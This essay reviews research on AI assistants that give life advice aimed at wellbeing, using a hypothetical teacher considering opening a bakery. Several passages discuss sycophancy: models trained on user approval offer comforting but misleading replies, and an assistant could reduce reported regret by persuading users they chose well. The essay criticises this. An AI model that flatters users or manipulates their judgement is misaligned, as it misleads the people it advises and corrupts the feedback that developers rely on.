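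*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research programme for AI that supports human flourishing as well as avoiding harm. The group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare AI safety to psychology, where researchers concentrated on illness for most of the twentieth century and then found that they couldn't use their measures of illness to determine what a good life was. Besides hedonism, desire theories and objective lists, they discuss perfectionism, the view that people flourish by exercising their human capacities well. They don't want developers to pick one of the four, because what these theories value often supports what the others value. For example, courage may help someone reach a worthwhile goal, and reaching it may make her happy.

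That is often true, but people tend to ask for advice when it isn't. If the bakery would make Nadia more accomplished but less cheerful, the theories conflict, and an assistant that respects all of them can't yet make a recommendation.

Laukkonen and colleagues' more useful suggestion is that users and communities should decide what a system aims at. A user might authorise an assistant to hold her to her own higher goals, which they call consented guidance, rather than let someone else set her goals. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, further supports this by arguing that nobody has much reason to choose an adviser with a built-in creed, such as utilitarianism or Calvinism, unless she already partly accepts it.

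An assistant could start with advice that holds on every theory of wellbeing Nadia takes seriously, such as advice to avoid losing her flat. It could then tell her where its advice depends on what she thinks matters. For example, the school might look better if she cares most about pleasant days, and the bakery if she cares most about making something of her own. Current assistants could already do this, since they would only need to state their assumptions. It would help less with someone like Darwall's depressed man, because he doesn't think his own good is worth pursuing.

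### Evidence about this user

If Nadia types only "Should I leave teaching to open a bakery?", the assistant has no information about her savings, her school's willingness to rehire her, or the market stall she once ran. It can only give advice that suits a typical person who asks that question.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a person's circumstances matter to the safety of AI advice. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and money, and another AI model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale. It rated the answers once for a generic user and once for particular people, using profiles of their income, debts, health and other circumstances. Professionals in health care and finance wrote the profiles.

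The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user and 5 or 6 for people in secure circumstances. The same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for people with several serious problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation.

In a second experiment, adding personal facts about the user to each question closed only part of this gap. The researchers added one, three or five facts before the models answered, and the score for the most vulnerable people rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. The facts that professionals thought most relevant and the ones that users said they would be most likely to mention made no significant difference to the score relative to each other. The two lists largely overlapped.

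No human experts checked these ratings, so part of the drop could come from the judge marking down any answer to someone in difficulty. A drop is still plausible, and all three models showed one. Nadia has savings and a secure job, so a rating for a generic user might be about right for her. It would probably be too high if she were also in debt and supporting a sick parent.

ChatGPT and Claude can now remember earlier conversations, a feature that Kempermann and colleagues didn't test. Memory should help, but people tell an assistant only some of what happens to them. If Nadia mostly opens the assistant at two in the morning, when she is fed up with marking, its memory will contain a lot about her worst evenings and nothing about the lessons that went well. Her brother has seen her on good days too. An assistant can partly make up for this gap by asking her what a good week at school is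 like.

### Predicting what a person would choose

Medicine offers the most direct tests of whether a computer can predict what an individual wants. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that medical records would probably contain, and a third used more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time.

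In the smaller sample that Meier and colleagues took from the same Swiss survey programme, 63.3% of people wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar among the 1,811, someone who always answered "yes" would have been right about 63% of the time. The best model, which used information about each person, would then have been only about seven percentage points more accurate.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a more ambitious tool, a language model trained on the individual patient's data. They cite a study in which a model personalised with interviews predicted people's preferences, attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks. But Marchegiani points out in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) that this model had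 access to the interview when it answered. A model trained on years of scattered messages would probably do worse.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.7% agreement with an AI agent designed to represent people's values when they plan their future medical care. People can correct such an agent while they are still planning, but not if they later become unconscious.

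These results suggest that an assistant would learn more about Nadia by interviewing her at length than by collecting facts about her age, income and occupation. They don't show that it could tell her whether to open a bakery, because the research, like the studies of relatives, tested predictions of people's wishes, not of what would be good for them.

### How far ahead to look, and whose values to use

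If the assistant checked on Nadia a month after the bakery opened, she would be exhausted and short of money, and it would conclude that she should have stayed at the school. Ten years later it might conclude the opposite. How long to wait before judging depends on the decision. The next morning is late enough to judge whether someone should have sent an angry email, but a career change takes years to judge. Developers usually replace their models sooner than that, so the model that advised Nadia would probably be out of use before anyone knew whether its advice was right.

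A longer horizon is also harder because Nadia's values may change. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that personalises its advice can "drop anchor" and keep to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever she values now. Always keeping to the old values would prevent it from recognising a real change, while always adopting the new ones would make it follow every passing mood. Neither policy would suit everyone. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably.

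Lang imagines an assistant with two models of its user, one of who she is and one of who she would like to be. Its advice aims to help her become more like the person she would like to be. Suppose Nadia told such an assistant last year that she wanted to be financially secure by fifty. When it reminds her of this now, she replies that security isn't important to her. The assistant may have misunderstood her last year, she may have changed her mind since, or she may still value security but deny it because she is tired of marking and the bakery is tempting.

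The user's wording may help. A misunderstanding is more likely if she says she never cared about security, and a real change is more likely if she says she no longer cares. But someone giving in to temptation can sincerely say either. Lang therefore wants the assistant and the user to reason together, with the assistant asking why she thinks differently now and explaining why it has doubts. It asks for more explanation if the change is large, sudden and hard to account for. She doesn't have to defend her new values, only give it reason to believe they are hers. If the matter is still unclear, the assistant should leave its models as they are until it has more evidence.

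A good friend might talk to her this way, but waiting for more evidence favours the values Nadia held last year, because the assistant will keep basing its advice on them until she convinces it that she has changed. It would be better to tell her what it would recommend under each set of values and let her say which are hers. Lang also recognises that people may accept what a machine tells them about themselves, and that the belief can then become self-fulfilling. Nadia's brother has spent years telling her that she needs security. An assistant that had learned this from her old messages could repeat it with apparently better evidence.

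### A measure, and what a score leaves out

To find out later how Nadia was doing, the assistant would need a way to measure her wellbeing. In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) suggest a questionnaire that researchers have used in many countries. It has twelve questions, two on each of six areas of life: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. VanderWeele and Teubner regard the first five as ends in themselves and financial security as a means to them. Other researchers' questionnaires include autonomy, personal growth or achievement.

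Suppose someone could see how Nadia would score after five more years at the school and after five years in the bakery. These invented scores are out of ten.

| Area of life | School | Bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 6 | 7 |
| Health | 8 | 6 |
| Meaning | 5 | 9 |
| Character | 7 | 7 |
| Relationships | 7 | 6 |
| Financial security | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 42 | 42 |

The bakery and the school have equal totals. If financial security is only a means and shouldn't count separately, the bakery scores higher, by 35 to 33. If health matters twice as much as anything else, the school scores higher, by 50 to 48. A questionnaire can record how Nadia's life is going in each area, but someone still has to decide how much each area counts. She could do that herself, preferably before she knows which choice her weights would favour.

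Developers can't wait five years to test a model, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method for grading the answers. Some now grade whether a model's answers support flourishing in areas such as relationships, health and money. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, these tests are largely limited to single questions and answers. They can't show whether months of use help a person grow or make her dependent.

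Laukkonen and colleagues want long-term studies, along with short-term signs that might predict the long-term results. One sign is whether someone feels more capable and more in control of her life after using an assistant. Another is whether the assistant teaches her to do a task while helping her with it. After a few sessions, Nadia might be able to draw up a budget for the bakery by herself. That would be useful and easy to check, but she could learn to budget well and still be miserable after opening the bakery.

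Even a benchmark based on people's actual lives would provide little information about a single user. If 900 of 1,000 teachers thinking of resigning would be better off staying, a model that told all of them to stay would score 90%. It could get that score without any information about the individual teachers, and it would be wrong about all 100 who should leave. Nadia needs to know which group she belongs to, and she can't work that out from the score.

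### Why approval is poor feedback

Developers already collect a lot of feedback, but little of it shows whether advice worked. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. In a common method of training, people compare two replies and choose the one they prefer, and the model learns to produce more replies like it. This works well for computer code or a summary, because people can often tell at once whether the reply is good, but when the reply is advice about their own lives, they can tell at once only whether they like it.

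One example is a user who keeps asking an assistant about a romantic interest who sends mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" is a comforting answer, and it may be reasonable on any one evening. Repeated over several weeks, it can keep the user from facing the truth, but a rater who sees one reply at a time would not penalise it.

Asking people much later how things turned out raises another difficulty, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. Suppose Nadia has forty conversations with the assistant, opens the bakery and is unhappy a year later. The cause might be a reply in March about the lease or one in June about staff, or something outside the conversations, such as a broken oven or a remark from a baker. The developer can learn almost nothing from one disappointing result about which conversations should have gone differently. Training therefore tends to rely on signals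 that arrive often, such as approval and continued use.

Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to get better signals of a user's wellbeing. The easiest is to grade each reply for qualities that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or see another person's point of view. Researchers would still have to check that these qualities lead to better lives. The most demanding is to follow people over time and train the model to prefer whole conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

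Between these, developers could train a second model to predict from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out for the user. If it predicts 5 out of 10 before a reply and 6 afterwards, the assistant immediately earns one point. In the simplest version, the points from a conversation add up to the last prediction minus the first, so the assistant gains nothing by upsetting someone and then consoling her. This helps to spread credit among the replies, but developers would still have to decide what counts as turning out well. If the second model had learned to predict the best outcomes for people with pensions, the assistant would earn points for keeping Nadia at the school.

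Large numbers of users help with some of this. Suppose a developer randomly assigns people to two versions of an assistant and later asks how satisfied they are with their lives. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference by the usual statistical test, it needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/d²

people in each group, where d is the average difference between the groups and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the better version raises satisfaction by a tenth of a point and σ is two points, n is about 6,300. A large company could easily find that many volunteers. It would then know which version was better on average, but not whether either had been right about Nadia.

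### A mode that people choose

Anderson and colleagues propose that each company offer at least one widely available, optional mode that it trains and tests for long-term wellbeing, rather than retrain every assistant for every purpose. Volunteers would answer follow-up surveys days or weeks after a conversation. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate the model, and later to train it if the surveys proved reliable.

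The user would also choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her when it matters. Nadia might want a concierge to fill in the lease application, a collaborator to compare budgets and a coach to ask why she has put off speaking to the head teacher. Whenever the assistant disagreed with her, it would briefly explain why, citing her own goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it. It would also watch for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or growing dependence on it for ordinary decisions. If it noticed one, it could slow down, mention the pattern and ask whether she wanted a different role.

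Some people will object that follow-up surveys are intrusive and that the answers will be too patchy to use. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult, but reply that the surveys should be voluntary, collect as little as possible and protect privacy. They add that companies already train models on engagement and similar signals, which can also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. This is a good reason to try the surveys, but it doesn't make the answers reliable. People whose lives have gone badly may stop replying, which would make the advice look better than it was.

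Reported regret is an unreliable measure of a user's wellbeing, because an assistant could lower it either by helping the user choose well or by persuading them afterwards that they had. Follow-up surveys should therefore ask about the user's sleep, debts and friendships as well as whether they are glad of their decision.

Another objection is that any mode designed for people's wellbeing will impose somebody's values on them. Under the proposed protections, users choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and can switch it off. Anderson and colleagues concede that default settings, labels and screen design can still steer people, and want outsiders to be able to audit these too. They don't discuss the further problem that someone who wants only praise will probably not choose the coach, though she may need one more than most people do.

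Others think approval is the right target for a general assistant, because most people want one that is pleasant and does as they ask. Anderson and colleagues can accept this, since the default would stay as it is. They are more doubtful that companies could simply add a "coach" button to an existing model, because they expect the model to keep drifting back towards agreement if its training still rewards approval.

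The proposal deals better with flattery than with misjudgement. The paper argues that mentors and therapists earn trust by being willing to tell people what they don't want to hear. But Nadia's brother does this every evening, and a coach trained not to flatter could be as stubborn and as wrong about her as he is. The follow-up surveys are the more important part of the proposal, because only they could show the company that its coach gives bad advice.

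### One brother and one model

More than a billion people use AI systems directly each month, according to figures that Laukkonen and colleagues cite, so an assistant's mistakes can affect many more people than a brother's can.

Suppose 10,000 people would each be better off leaving a secure job. Each asks a brother, who has a 40% chance of wrongly believing that security matters more than anything else. If the brothers form their beliefs independently, about 4,000 people will get bad advice, and the number will almost always be between 3,800 and 4,200. Now suppose all 10,000 ask the same model instead, and it has a 40% chance of having picked up that belief in training. The expected number is still 4,000, but there is now a 40% chance that everyone gets the bad advice and a 60% chance that no one does.

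It also makes a second opinion less useful. Nadia can check her brother's advice with a friend whose own family took more risks. But if she wants to check the assistant's advice, the friend may have asked the same assistant, and she will learn little from their agreement. After some years there might be fewer former teachers running bakeries, so she would have fewer people to ask what it was like.

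An assistant that personalises its advice might still use the same faulty method for every user, for example by treating each year in a job as evidence that the person loves security. Errors can also fall mainly on one group. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. A system that learned from such records could misjudge the same kinds of patient in every hospital that used it.

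An error shared by every copy of a model is in one respect easier to deal with than the separate errors of thousands of human advisers, because a company can correct the model for everyone at once. But the company has to notice the error first. VanderWeele and Teubner recommend randomised trials that measure how particular AI products affect people's flourishing. A trial might show that a cautious version of an assistant left people worse off, even if no single user could have known it.

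Laukkonen and colleagues also want many institutions and communities to oversee and adapt AI systems, so that no single body decides what flourishing is for everyone. That should make errors less uniform, but it wouldn't make them rare, since a whole town can share a mistaken belief, such as that no sensible person gives up a teaching post.

### When to say "I cannot judge this"

An adviser who lacks the evidence to judge should say so, but a language model can give a fluent answer without that evidence. Marchegiani makes this point about models that predict what an unconscious patient would want. If the patient's messages contain relevant evidence, doctors and relatives would do better to read them directly. If they don't, the model still answers, using patterns among other people. It may have learned, for example, that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse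 life support. Because it has also learned the patient's writing style, its guess may sound just like her.

Marchegiani proposes a tool that searches for what the patient actually said and shows it word for word, with the date, source and context. If it finds nothing, the relatives can see that they have no statement to rely on. An assistant could similarly show Nadia what she wrote instead of telling her that she values security. She would see that in January, the week her car broke down, she wrote about wanting a pension, and that she hasn't mentioned it since. She could then decide how much that message meant.

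Earp and colleagues reply to a related worry, that nobody can check a prediction about a patient who can no longer answer. They point out that this is also true of relatives' predictions. The best researchers can do is test every method on people who can still answer, as the studies of relatives did. This is reasonable when doctors have to act and can't ask the patient. But an assistant can ask Nadia, and she doesn't have to decide tonight, so it has less excuse for guessing.

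A workable rule is for the assistant to make no recommendation when what it doesn't know could reverse its advice. Suppose again that a good bakery would benefit Nadia twice as much as a bad one would harm her, so that leaving is better if the chance of a good one is above one third. If the assistant knows only that the chance is between 20% and 60%, it can't tell whether she should leave, because one third falls within that range. If it learned enough to raise the bottom of the range to 40%, it could recommend leaving, although it would still be very unsure how the bakery would turn out.

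The rule works only if the range reflects the assistant's actual uncertainty. An assistant has no good way to tell whether its ranges are too narrow unless it learns what happened to the people it advised, and current assistants mostly lack that feedback. Answering "I cannot judge this" to every question would be no better, since Nadia would learn nothing from it.

She should get a different answer to each part of her question. The assistant can tell her what she would risk under the lease, if it has read it. It can work out how many loaves she would have to sell to cover the rent, and say how sure it is of the prices. It can point out where the things she has said about her working life seem to conflict. It can't tell her whether she would be glad to have the bakery in ten years, and it should say so. It should then suggest that she ask the school for a term's leave and spend it working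 for a baker.
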